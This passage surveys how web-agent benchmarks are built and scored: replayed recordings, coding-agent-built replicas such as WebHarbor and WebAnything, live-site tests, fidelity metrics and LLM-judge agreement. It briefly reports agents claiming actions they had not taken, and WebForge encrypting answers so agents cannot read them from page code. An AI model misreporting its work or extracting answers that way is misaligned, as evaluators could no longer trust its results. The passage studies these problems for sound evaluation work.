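Volatile values often come from the clock or a random number generator, so a replay tool can avoid some misses by controlling both. The usual method is to insert a script at the top of each page that replaces the functions for getting the time and random numbers before the site's own scripts run. The new clock starts at the moment of the recording, and the new generator gives the same sequence of numbers on every visit. Chromium includes "deterministic.js" with its replay program, presumably for this purpose.

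In the example above, the shop's script would then generate the token 8f3a again. The time would still differ by a few seconds if the agent worked faster or slower than the person. A tool could stop the clock, but then scripts that wait for time to pass may never continue. The random numbers also match the recorded ones only as long as the scripts generate them in the same order as before.

Hantke and colleagues warn that a page can bypass the replacement functions by recovering the browser's originals, and that some advertising code does so. They insert a script in the same way to count function calls. The inserted script also doesn't affect the browser itself, which may discard a replayed cookie whose expiry date has passed.

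The date matters to the agent too. One task in Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark is to select 21 March 2025 as a departure date. If the page's clock shows the real date in October 2026, a typical date picker opens 19 months after that date and may not allow past dates.

### How misses add up

A single page can trigger dozens of requests, so even a good match rate can leave many runs with a missing piece. Suppose a task needs $n$ requests and each finds its response independently with probability $p$. The chance that the replay serves all of them is $p^n$. For 200 requests:

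- with $p = 0.99$, it is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so about 13% of runs get everything they need
- with $p = 0.999$, it is $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, or about 82% of runs

To reach 95%, the tool could miss only about one request in 3,900. The six recordings in *TRACE* contain hundreds to thousands of requests each. If a run needed 1,000 requests, a tool with a match rate of 0.999 would serve all of them in only 37% of runs.

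These numbers are illustrative. Many requests go to advertisers and trackers, which the agent doesn't need, and the draft's tool blocks them during replay. Misses also aren't independent in practice. If the rules overlook one volatile parameter, every request that contains it fails in every run. At the same average miss rate, clustered misses leave more runs intact than the formula predicts, but they break the same tasks every time. Rerunning those tasks doesn't help, though one new rule may fix them all.

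### Weblica-Cache

Someone has to write the matching rules for each site, normally by studying its traffic by hand. Kar and colleagues automated this work to build Weblica-Cache, a large collection of recorded sites for training agents.

An agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B first does a task on the live site while Playwright records everything. The system then plays the session back and collects the cache misses. For each miss, it finds the most similar request in the recording and reports which parameters differ, since these are probably volatile. It uses these reports to generate rules for the site, along with synthetic responses for requests that don't matter.

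Next, they test the rules with the network cut off, because a request that reached the live site would get a normal response and hide the miss. Finally, they keep a session only if the agent completes its task on the cached site.

The final filter catches some false matches as well as misses, because a wrong page often makes the task impossible, but it can't catch all of them. A parameter that differs between two visits may be a page number or sorting option rather than a session token. If the system strips it, the original task may still work while other paths through the site lead to the wrong pages.

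Kar and colleagues took their tasks from InstaV3, a dataset that covers 146,000 websites, and kept 15,600 environments. They don't report how many recordings failed, so readers can't calculate the method's success rate. But replay made it practical to build far more environments than WebArena's six sites.

The filtering removes sites that block recording or depend heavily on their servers, as well as tasks that the recording agent couldn't do, so an agent would probably score higher on these tasks than on a random sample of tasks from the same websites. The recordings also follow the paths that one model chose. Kar and colleagues train smaller models from the same family, which may well browse in similar ways, but a very different agent could leave the recorded paths more often and look worse than it is.

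This matters less in training than in testing, because a training set doesn't have to represent the web, and a task that no agent can solve gives no useful signal. Kar and colleagues also limit the damage from broken pages by discarding any training run that the language model judge labels "website failure" instead of success or failure. The judge can use this label when, for instance, the agent keeps trying a reasonable action and nothing happens, which is often what a cache miss looks like. But it can't recognise a false match that produces a normal-looking page.

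They describe cached sites as "a narrow and partial view of live websites", but training on them improved their agent's results on live sites. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) reuse the collection in *MintAct* to train a model that operates phones and desktops as well as browsers. They value it because it avoids network delays and bot detection. This isn't independent support, since the paper also comes from Apple and several people worked on both projects.

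### WARC-Bench

Srivastava and colleagues use recordings for testing and limit misses by keeping tasks short. Their "subtasks" are pieces of larger jobs, such as choosing a date, setting a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. A person can do each one in 1 to 20 actions.

The benchmark has 438 tasks. The 200 test tasks all use real sites. The other 238 are development tasks, for use while building an agent. Of these, 60 use real sites and 178 use sites that a language model generated. The 29 real sites include GitHub, Google Earth and Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. A tester probably couldn't host copies of the last two.

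There is no server database to inspect, so the benchmark checks the browser and the agent's answer in one of four ways:

- A short JavaScript function examines the page, for example to see whether a slider is set to 4.
- A URL matcher checks the browser's current address.
- A string matcher compares the agent's answer with a reference text.
- A JSON matcher compares structured answers, such as a total towing fee of 657.

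All four give the same result every time and don't depend on the steps the agent took. They can show that the slider is at 4, but not that the site would have saved the setting.

The best agent in the 2025 paper used Claude Sonnet 4 and completed 64.8% of the test tasks. Some of the other results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Development, generated sites | Development, real sites | Test, real sites |
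|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.2% | 51.7% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that agents do worse on real sites than on generated ones, and they argue for testing on real sites for that reason. Most of the models they ran did score lower on real sites, though GPT-4o did not. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored less than 3 points lower on the real development sites than on the generated ones, and another 17 points lower on the test tasks than on the real development tasks. The test tasks therefore seem to be harder for reasons other than using real sites.

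As with WebArena, the score depends on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64.8% with an agent that Srivastava and colleagues designed, but 47.2% with Anthropic's own computer-use agent.

The version of *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2026) at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives 64.8% as the highest score. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

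Although its tasks are short, WARC-Bench ranked models in nearly the same order as WebArena. Srivastava and colleagues ran six models on both benchmarks, leaving out WebArena's map tasks. Only second and third place were swapped, and those two models scored just a point apart on WARC-Bench. Six models is a small sample, though, and two of them were versions of two others that the team had trained further.

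They also name several limits of their method. Unrecorded interactions don't work unless the saved scripts can handle them. Sites that use Cloudflare for protection against bots and attacks often can't be archived. URLs that contain timestamps, random numbers or session identifiers need careful handling.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording only covers the paths that somebody took while making it. If that person opened the product pages for two kettles and the agent tries to open the page for a third, that page is missing. The saved scripts partly make up for this, because opening a menu or moving a slider often needs no new request, so short tasks on a single page suit replay well. For longer tasks, testers can record several sessions and combine them, and Chromium's program has a command for merging archives. But recordings from different days may contain different prices for the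 same kettle.

Missing pages can also cause an agent to fail when it takes a better route than the person who made the recording. If that person browsed by category, the recording may lack the results an agent needs when it uses the search box. WebArena's checks are designed to accept any route to the right result, but even with such checks, an agent can fail in a replay because pages along its route are missing.

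Purchases are especially difficult to replay because no live server keeps track of what the agent has done. One task in *TRACE* is to buy a lacrosse ball on Amazon with a saved card and the default address. An agent that repeats the recorded steps can get the recorded confirmation. If it changes the quantity or the address, it gets either no matching response or the confirmation for the order in the recording. Kar and colleagues turned to generated sites partly because such tasks are hard to capture in a recording.

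Recordings of logged-in sessions may also contain passwords and session cookies. The tool in *TRACE* extracts credentials into a separate data field so that testers can replace them with dummy values before sharing the recording. The replayed login then has to work with a password that differs from the recorded one. If the matching rules ignore the password, the replayed site will accept any password, and the test can't verify that the agent typed the right one.

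Search has too many possible inputs to record. A query for "1.7 litre steel kettle" has no recorded response if the person who made the recording searched only for "kettle", and a looser matching rule that returns the "kettle" results makes the site's search look worse than it is. Many sites also request search suggestions after every few keystrokes, so an agent that pastes a whole word can produce different requests from a person who typed it.

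Streaming connections don't fit the method. Live chats, auctions and price tickers commonly use WebSockets, which begin with an HTTP request and then let the browser and server send messages at any time. A list of requests and responses can't represent these messages. Such connections are fairly common. Hantke and colleagues counted 1,455 requests to open a WebSocket when they loaded 8,544 popular sites.

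Some sites block recording, so the recorder in *TRACE* uses a browser with anti-detection scripts. Even when this works, the replay has no working bot detector, because the detector's server is missing. A collection of recordings therefore contains too few protected sites, and those it does contain are easier to use than the originals.

### How closely a replayed page matches the original

Hantke and colleagues measured what is lost in replay even when nobody clicks. They loaded about 10,000 popular sites, saved the traffic in both HAR and WARC, and replayed it with standard tools. On each site they counted how often scripts called certain browser functions, mostly ones for the page's visual style. They could compare 8,150 sites, with 42,179 separate counts.

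Only 54% of the counts were the same on replay as on the live visit, for both HAR and WARC. About 42% were lower and the rest were higher. (The paper reports 37% lower for HAR, but its own figures, 17,557 of 42,179, come to 42%.) Lower counts had several causes. For example, Google ads showed only a static logo on replay because the advertising server wasn't there to fill them. Counts were higher because some recurring calls started earlier without network delay.

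This is a strict measure, since 99 calls instead of 100 counts as a mismatch, and the average difference per site was only 13% to 14%. Much of the difference probably doesn't matter to an agent, which can buy a kettle without seeing the ads. Missing event handlers are more worrying. An event handler is code that runs when, say, somebody clicks a button. The same study found 1,644 sites whose scripts added event handlers to the page as text when live, but only 1,472 when replaying WARC and 1,368 when replaying HAR. Some of the missing handlers may belong to ads, but a button without its handler does nothing when the agent clicks it.

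They replayed these pages in the same browser they had used to record them. Recordings replay less accurately as browsers change. Hantke and colleagues give the example of secure pages that load scripts over an insecure connection. Chromium allowed this before 2015 and has blocked it since, so a page recorded in 2010 may lose some of its scripts in a current browser even if the recording is complete. A tester could keep the old browser along with the recording, but Hantke and colleagues say the exact setup often can't be recreated.

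## The case for rebuilding commercial sites as working replicas

A tester cannot host Amazon's own software or rely on a recording to test purchases there, so the remaining option is to rebuild the site. On a replica, an agent can log in, book a room or cancel an order, and later pages reflect the change. The tester can then undo everything in seconds.

The tester also decides what the site contains, which helps them work out why an agent failed. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten sites modelled on real ones and filled them with new data for each of 1,800 tasks. Exactly one item meets all the conditions of each task. Harder tasks include items that look the same in the search results but differ in details such as the seller, so the agent has to open each one to tell them apart. The sites also log which items the agent opens.

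Two small models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, completed similar shares of these tasks (37.1% and 34.4%). The logs show that UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), while GUI-Owl more often finished the task once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%). This difference would be hard to measure on a live shop, where the tester doesn't know how many items fit the request.

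### REAL

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 widely used websites for shopping, travel, communication and professional networking, along with 112 tasks. The replicas have slightly altered names, such as Omnizon for Amazon, Udriver for Uber and NetworkIn for LinkedIn.

REAL's replicas are built with Next.js, a web application framework, and hosted on Vercel, according to *WAREX* (2025), which injects faults into REAL and other benchmarks. Agents reach the replicas over the internet, so testers have nothing to install. This makes REAL much easier to set up than WebArena, but testers who use the hosted copies depend on someone else to keep them online and unchanged.

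REAL can score a run with either a program that checks what has changed in the browser's local storage or a language model that judges the result. *WAREX* uses the language model because it is "more accurate than the hard-coded local storage validator". This is a bit surprising, since exact checks are one of the main reasons to build a replica. The audits of WebArena also showed that access to a site's state is useful only with a good rule for checking it.

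Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page collects results from 44 agents and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, ranks first with 74.7%. The page covers 233 tasks, about twice as many as the paper, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### Replicas for a few dollars

Eleven sites are a small part of the web, and building a replica of even one large site used to take a lot of work. Coding agents, which write, run and debug programs with little supervision, have made it much easier.

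In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of 149 real sites and had it rebuild each one with a database and a reset script. GPT-5.2 then opened each rebuilt site in a browser, looked for faults and fixed them. A site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including the tasks, which puts the whole collection, called VeriEnv, at about $540.

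The coding agent also writes a small Python library that reads the site's data directly. A language model uses this library to write tasks and the checks for them. One task on a copy of Apartments.com is to sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. A short program runs the same search through the library and stores the result, "Reed-Hill Apartments", as the correct answer.

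Four graduate students examined a sample of the sites and tasks. Of the functions they tried, 90% worked, with search the weakest at 81%. They rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5 and could carry out 90% of the tasks. But the automatic check gave the right result for only 76% of tasks, mostly because a reset could fill the database with different random data and leave the stored answer out of date. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the checking programs fixes this.

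A subtler problem is that the program for the Columbus task never interacts with the page. If the sort menu is broken, the library still returns an answer, so the task looks valid even though an agent can't complete it as intended.

### How volunteers and coding agents built WebHarbor

*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines coding agents with human reviewers to build replicas. Its collection has 153 replicas and 3,518 tasks. It covers every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two live-site benchmarks where bot detection and outdated tasks had spoiled many runs.

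Nobody can rebuild all of Amazon or YouTube, so the tasks determine how much of a site the team builds. For WebVoyager's 15 sites they started from its 643 existing tasks. For the others, volunteers listed each site's main functions, a language model turned these into possible tasks, and the volunteers revised them. The coding agent's instructions have five stages:

1. Explore the live site in a real browser, record its pages and controls, and write a web application that imitates them. The images come from the site itself or from similar public sources.
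2. Write 15 to 20 tasks that cover the site's main functions, including some that take at least five steps.
3. Attempt every task through the browser. When a page, form or database record is missing, add it, reset the site and start the task again.
4. Remove shortcuts. An agent shouldn't be able to read the answer off a search result when the task is meant to require opening a page. Each task also needs at least five near misses, which are items that fail exactly one condition, such as a suitable kettle that costs slightly too much.
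5. Freeze the database. After a reset, the running copy has to match the frozen one byte for byte.

A reset takes 6.7 seconds on average. The frozen database also allows strict checks, because a program can compare the data before and after a run. In one task on the replica of Compass, an American property site, the agent must log in, create a collection called "Austin top picks" and add exactly two homes to it. The check can require those changes and fail an agent that alters anything else. About 32% of WebHarbor's tasks require a login and 36% change saved data.

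WebHarbor's pages are also fuller than those of several other collections that coding agents built. One of these is WebArena-Infinity, a 2026 project by WebArena's first author, Shuyan Zhou, that generates sites from documentation, specifications and pictures. Wang and colleagues counted what each collection contains:

| Collection | Sites | Pages per site | Images per site | Lines of code per site |
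|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Infinity | 13 | 8.8 | 0 | 4,734 |
| AutoWebWorld | 29 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 3,589 |
| CUA-Gym | 98 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 5,913 |
| WebHarbor | 153 | 37.3 | 1,319.9 | 6,611 |

The image counts matter most for agents that work from screenshots. They are less useful for judging what an agent can do on a site, and some demanding tasks in WebArena-Infinity have no images. In one, the agent must approve a pharmacy's substitution of one drug for another, then write the new prescription with the right dose and number of refills.

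### What the human reviewers caught

Wang and colleagues added human review after a pilot of 26 sites. Thirteen had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. They explain that a coding agent can get a task to work and still leave the rest of the page wrong or too simple.

Reviewers compare each replica with the live site, carry out every task and send a list of defects back to the coding agent. Each site goes through two or three rounds of one to two hours each, so reviewing now takes much more effort than producing the code. Reviewing 153 sites takes roughly 300 to 900 hours, which volunteers did as part of a five-month project with 57 contributors.

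The tasks may already be too easy for the best models. On a test set of 306 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% when graded by checking programs and 95.4% when graded by an AI judge. Wang and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated for frontier models, though this depends on which score is more accurate.

### WebAnything's separate verifier

In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to build replicas without having people review or repair each site. They say bad replicas result because screenshots don't show how a site behaves and because a coding agent that checks its own work overlooks mistakes.

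Their first program, the builder, therefore collects more evidence from the real site. It saves each page's structure, styling, images and fonts, and what the page looked like before and after each action. It records open and closed menus separately, even if the address is the same. The builder then writes the replica from this material and tests it.

The team then freezes the replica, and a second program, the verifier, opens it without access to the builder's conversation. It compares the replica with the evidence and can't edit the code. When it finds a difference, one of two things happens:

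- If the evidence already shows what should have happened, the builder repairs the replica. On a copy of the design tool Figma, for example, the box for writing comments opened in the wrong place, and the builder moved it.
- If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the builder goes back to the real site and captures the missing part.

The verifier then checks the new version. It rejected the replica in 139 of the 219 cases where the builder's own tests had passed. Xie and colleagues found clear evidence of a defect in only 39 of these 139, partly because the two programs often checked different things or different versions. In one direct comparison, on a copy of a site called Stashmedia, the builder had reported no broken images and no requests to outside servers, but the verifier found both on three pages of the same version.

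The records support the repair step better than the recapture step. They confirm 18 repaired problems on six sites, but only two sites where the builder went back for more evidence, and they don't establish that doing so solved the original problem.

WebAnything has produced 244 replicas, but this counts any site whose homepage loads and for which the team has a screenshot. Two of those screenshots, for Cohere and United Airlines, are blank. The team looked more closely at only 113 of the 244 sites and found no confirmed problems on 70 of them. In an earlier group of 85 sites, 15 of the real sites blocked the process, so replicas share some of replay's bias towards sites that are easy to capture.

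The recorded cost averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some model calls and the cost of running the browsers. The replicas may be harder to share than to build, because both teams copy real companies' designs and images, which they warn may be protected. Xie and colleagues suggest future releases could prioritise the software over the replicas. Other researchers could then build their own copies, but these would differ, making scores harder to compare.

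### Sites that copy nothing

Coding agents can also invent sites. Kar and colleagues, whose recorded sites can't handle most purchases, built a second collection this way, Weblica-Synth. Its sites aren't strictly replicas, since none of them imitates a particular website.

Kar and colleagues had a model attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and used GPT-5.2 to list the skills those tasks required, such as picking a date or using a map. For each new site, they combined a skill with one of 1,160 subjects, such as banking or yoga studios, and one of 961 visual styles. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote the site and at least ten tasks. Without the random subjects and styles, the sites looked much the same.

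Training on the collection's 2,810 sites also helps agents on live sites. Kar and colleagues acknowledge "a potential sim-to-real gap", since skills learned on invented sites may not carry over fully to real ones. The invented sites have no originals, so nobody can measure this gap by comparing pages.

Yuan and colleagues' WebForge also uses invented sites, but for testing. One AI agent plans a task, a second builds the site, and a third fixes faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the intended solution in a real browser to check that it works. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed this check. The other 26% still had problems after the repair step, such as a solution that depended on a button that never appeared.

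The sites in both collections have no server, so the browser receives all their data, including the answers. An agent that can read the page's code might find them there. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and hide the answers behind misleading codes.

### How to measure a replica's fidelity

When a replica copies a real site, Xie and colleagues use three automatic measures to compare its pages with saved copies of the originals.

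Pixel similarity compares two screenshots of the same size, colour value by colour value:

$$\text{Pixel} = 1 - \frac{1}{255\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i|,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $n$ colour values of the two images, each from 0 to 255. This measure is generous because web pages are mostly background. If 90% of both pages is the same white and the rest differs by half the colour range, the score is still about 0.95.

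Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the result stable. The page's score is the average over all windows, and identical pages score 1. SSIM is better than pixel similarity at detecting missing text or a different picture. But it also drops if a banner pushes the whole page down by 20 pixels, which would hardly matter to an agent.

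Text F1 compares the words on the two pages. Precision is the share of the replica's words that also occur on the real page, recall is the share of the real page's words that occur in the replica, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the real page has 1,000 words and the replica has 400, of which 300 match. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.30 and F1 is about 0.43. Word order doesn't count, so a replica with all the right prices next to the wrong products gets a perfect score.

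People can catch such mistakes. Three annotators saw the real page next to two replicas, without knowing who had made each replica, and agreed on which replica was closer to the real page.

All of these methods judge a page without using it, whereas interaction tests check whether its features work. A tester lists what a site should let users do, such as search, log in or save an item, then cuts off the outside network and tries each one. The strictest score is the share of all planned tests that pass, so a test that can't run because the feature is missing counts against the replica.

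### Looks against behaviour

Xie and colleagues used these methods to compare WebAnything with WebHarbor on five sites: Apple, arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face. The visual comparisons cover 14 page states, each a particular page in a particular condition.

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| SSIM | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Text F1 | 0.854 | 0.262 |
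| Page states judged closer to the original (2 ties) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Page states with severe differences | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Planned capabilities covered | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

WebAnything's replicas looked more like the original sites, while WebHarbor's reproduced more of their functions. The visual measures evaluate the observations $O$ in a few states of the decision process, and the interaction tests evaluate its transitions $P$, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

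The result fits how the two teams work. WebAnything's builder records the appearance of pages in great detail, while WebHarbor's coding agents and reviewers go through each task until it works from start to finish.

Most of the tests that the replicas didn't pass involved features that were missing or that the testers couldn't reach. WebAnything's replicas passed 19 of the 20 tests that could run, and WebHarbor's passed all 23. VeriEnv's replicas failed more often on features that were present. On a different set of five sites, they passed 21 of 33 planned tests, and seven of the other 12 ran and failed. WebAnything's collection passed 29 of 33 on those sites, although some of its replicas there came from older work rather than the automatic process.

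The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Fourteen page states from five sites are very few. The gap in interaction tests is only four tests, and a different list could have reversed it.
- The saved pages from Apple and ESPN have display faults of their own. Without those two sites, the SSIM gap shrinks from 0.164 to 0.117.
- The team extracted the real pages' text with JavaScript switched off and the replicas' text with it switched on, so part of the difference in text F1 may come from the method.
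- A saved page favours the replica that somebody made closest to its date. ESPN's headlines change every day, so even a perfect replica from another month would score badly on text.
- The WebAnything team designed the comparison and tested its own system. That gives readers more reason to doubt the visual results, which favour WebAnything, than the interaction results, which don't.

They also compared replicas with fresh pages from the live web, using the five sites from the VeriEnv test. Of 12 planned page states, eight were unavailable because the site blocked the visit or showed a different page to visitors who weren't logged in. On another, VeriEnv's copy crashed because it needed an outside service. On the remaining three, VeriEnv had the higher SSIM for two Coursera pages, and WebAnything had the higher SSIM for a weather site's homepage. This is too little data to rank the systems,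 but WebAnything did not show the clear visual lead here that it had over WebHarbor.

SSIM can also mislead on a single page. For an arXiv abstract, WebHarbor scored 0.655 and WebAnything 0.631, even though WebHarbor's page was apparently a 404 error. Abstracts and error messages are both mostly white space, so they can score as similar.

### Where a replica stops

If WebHarbor's arXiv copy did lack that abstract, it was probably because no task needed it. A site built around a list of tasks is most faithful along the paths those tasks require and less complete elsewhere. This can make scores too high or too low.

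A replica with few items and many dead links can make the test too easy. The instructions for WebHarbor's coding agent suggest 50 to 200 main items per site, while WebArena's shop has about 90,000 products. An agent that would get lost among thousands of similar products may do fine among a dozen. Dead links can also reveal the right route, since an agent that finds most links empty will soon end up on the ones that work. Near-miss products make it harder to choose the right one, but they don't make the site bigger.

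It can also make the test too hard, as a replay can, because an agent that takes an unusual but sensible approach may need a page the team never built.

The replicas lack some of the real sites' behaviour because nobody outside the companies can fully observe it. A coding agent can see that a coupon took 10% off one order, but not the rule that decides which orders qualify. It has to guess, so the replica's checkout may accept a coupon that the real shop would reject. Wang and colleagues also replace interactive maps and live tickers with simplified or static versions. The replicas simulate other people only as far as a task requires. For example, one task on the replica of Thumbtack, a site for hiring local professionals, is to message a house cleaner and report the replies, so the replica's code has to produce those replies.

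WebAnything avoids part of the problem by building outwards from the homepage instead of from a list of tasks. But it then generates tasks from whatever the replica can do, and keeps only those that an agent has completed. If the replica has no returns page, no task will involve a return, and the omission won't lower any agent's score. VeriEnv and Weblica-Synth also generate their tasks from the finished site, so a high score on any of the three doesn't show how much of the real site the tasks cover.

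A fairer test would have people who have never seen the replica write tasks for the live site, then count how many of those tasks the replica supports. The capability lists in Xie and colleagues' interaction tests come closest. On those five sites, WebHarbor's replicas fell short on a fifth of the planned capabilities and WebAnything's on a quarter.

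## The case for testing on live sites

A live site has everything that its users encounter. Hosted applications, recordings and replicas contain only what somebody chose to install, record or rebuild, so they miss obstacles that their makers didn't know about. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, introduced a benchmark and an agent of the same name. They list floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates among the difficulties of the open web, but test on live sites anyway because users want current information and a useful agent has to cope with these difficulties.

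Live sites also vary between visitors, while a copy usually shows everyone the same version. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage depending on the visitor's country, that Amazon changes its language, and that sites in the European Union may have to ask for cookie consent.

Testers can add a live site to a test without building anything. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. This breadth seems to matter. Browser Use, an open-source agent, had a reported success rate of 89% on WebVoyager but completed only 30.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, according to human reviewers.

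Testing on live sites doesn't guarantee a demanding test. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live sites. Xue and colleagues wrote a trivial agent that types a query into Google and opens one of the results, and it completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

### How a live test runs

The procedure in Akkil and colleagues' benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, is typical of a careful live test:

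1. A script fills in each task's dates, so that a hotel search always starts, say, 20 days after the test.
2. The tester runs the agent on the named website, preferably from an American network address.
3. The tester records a video of the run, the time it took and the agent's final answer.
4. If a CAPTCHA or an outage stops the agent, a person may solve the CAPTCHA or the tester may start the task again. The agent gets no second try after its own mistakes, including software bugs.
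5. People watch the recording and decide whether the agent succeeded, using written criteria for that task.

The last step replaces the database check used on a hosted site. A list of correct answers wouldn't be enough, since He and colleagues could give a reasonably stable answer for only 22.3% of their tasks. The rest are open-ended, have many valid answers or depend on things like today's flight prices.

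*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle approach by checking "key nodes", steps that every successful run must include. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort, but it can filter and sort in either order. A program checks each key node, using the page's address where possible because redesigns change addresses less often than buttons. But reaching the last key node proved that the agent had finished the task in only 46 of the 104 test tasks.

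### What Emergence WebVoyager standardises

Besides auditing WebVoyager's tasks, Akkil and colleagues compared how other teams had run the benchmark and found that they reported scores under the same name despite using different tasks and rules. One company changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. The Browser Use team removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were merely difficult. It also had people recheck the runs that its automatic judge had marked failed or unclear, but not those marked successful, so corrections could only raise the score.

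| Source of variation | In earlier tests | In Emergence WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The agent could find a recipe anywhere | The task names the site, and an answer from another site fails |
| Wording | "Book" a hotel, though finding one was enough | "Find" a hotel |
| Dates | Fixed dates, many now past | Dates relative to the day of the test |
| Time of day | Locksmiths "open now" | Locksmiths open at 10:00 |
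| Location | Most teams didn't report it | An American address, as a recommendation |
| Blocks and outages | Two teams counted them as failures, most didn't say | Human help or a retry, for outside causes only |

They also replaced easy tasks, such as looking up the 100-metre world record, which a language model may be able to give without opening a browser. The new benchmark has 535 tasks, and its human judges agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

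OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from 2025, completed 68.6% of these tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. The 18-point gap shows how much a "WebVoyager score" depends on decisions that most reports leave out. It doesn't measure how far OpenAI overstated its result, because the new tasks are harder and OpenAI had removed an unknown number of old ones.

Some of the rules, such as requiring agents to use particular sites, make the test less like ordinary use. A person who wants a lasagna recipe rarely cares which site it comes from. Akkil and colleagues reply that companies often restrict agents to approved sites. Xue and colleagues also give up some realism when they assign each agent a starting page and tell it not to use Google, because they want to measure navigation.

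### How often automatic judges agree with people

Human review is slow, so most teams use a language model as the judge for at least some runs. The model gets the task, some of the screenshots and either the agent's answer or a list of its actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Studies have measured its agreement with people in quite different settings:

| Study | Judge | Runs | Agreement |
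|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4V, last screenshot only | 300 WebVoyager tasks, one agent | 75.3% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4V, all screenshots | The same | 85.3% |
| Xue and colleagues | WebVoyager's method, with GPT-4o or o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web, five agents | 73.9% or 78.7% |
| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge, with GPT-4o or o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web, six agents | 83.6% or 85.7% |
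| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge-7B, a cheaper version | The same | 87.0% |

Yuan and colleagues cite a lower figure from another project, BrowserArena, where GPT-4o agreed with people on 68% of agent runs.

WebVoyager's method did worse on Online-Mind2Web for two main reasons. Agents' final answers often included claims of actions they hadn't taken, and the judge accepted these claims. Some runs also had more than 100 screenshots, too many for the judge to handle well. WebJudge ignores the final answer. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and judges the run from those and the agent's actions.

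A raw agreement rate can look better than it is, because two judges who decide at random will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. He and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for their 85.3%, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.51. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a judge with the same success rate who guessed at random would already agree with people on 82% of runs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Agreement of 85% would then mean very little, and this matters more as agents improve.

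A judge's errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an agent's total score. WebJudge with o4-mini disagreed with people on about 14% of runs, but its success rates were off by only 3.8 points on average. The remaining errors can still distort comparisons. People put Operator 5 points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7 (61.3% against 56.3%), while this judge put it 11 points ahead (58.3% against 47.3%). A model may also give higher scores to agents that run on it. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each judged three versions of the same agent, one running on each model, and each gave the highest score to its own version.

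Programmed checks aren't always more accurate than a model acting as judge. Xue and colleagues compared the two on runs from three benchmarks with controlled sites, including WebArena. Success rates from the programmed checks differed from those based on human judgment by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. This weakens the objection that live testing needs a judge, at least when the alternative is programmed checks that nobody has audited.

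### Tasks that expire

Pan and colleagues are the usual source for how fast live tasks expire. They sampled 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset built on saved pages, and found that 96 (12%) were no longer possible on the live sites about a year after the dataset's release. The true rate is probably higher, because they had already left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time.

Xue and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks a year later and found 47% invalid or outdated. If 12% of the remaining tasks expired each year, only about 23% would be gone after two years. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted, since the 47% includes tasks whose recorded solution no longer worked, even if the task could still be completed another way.

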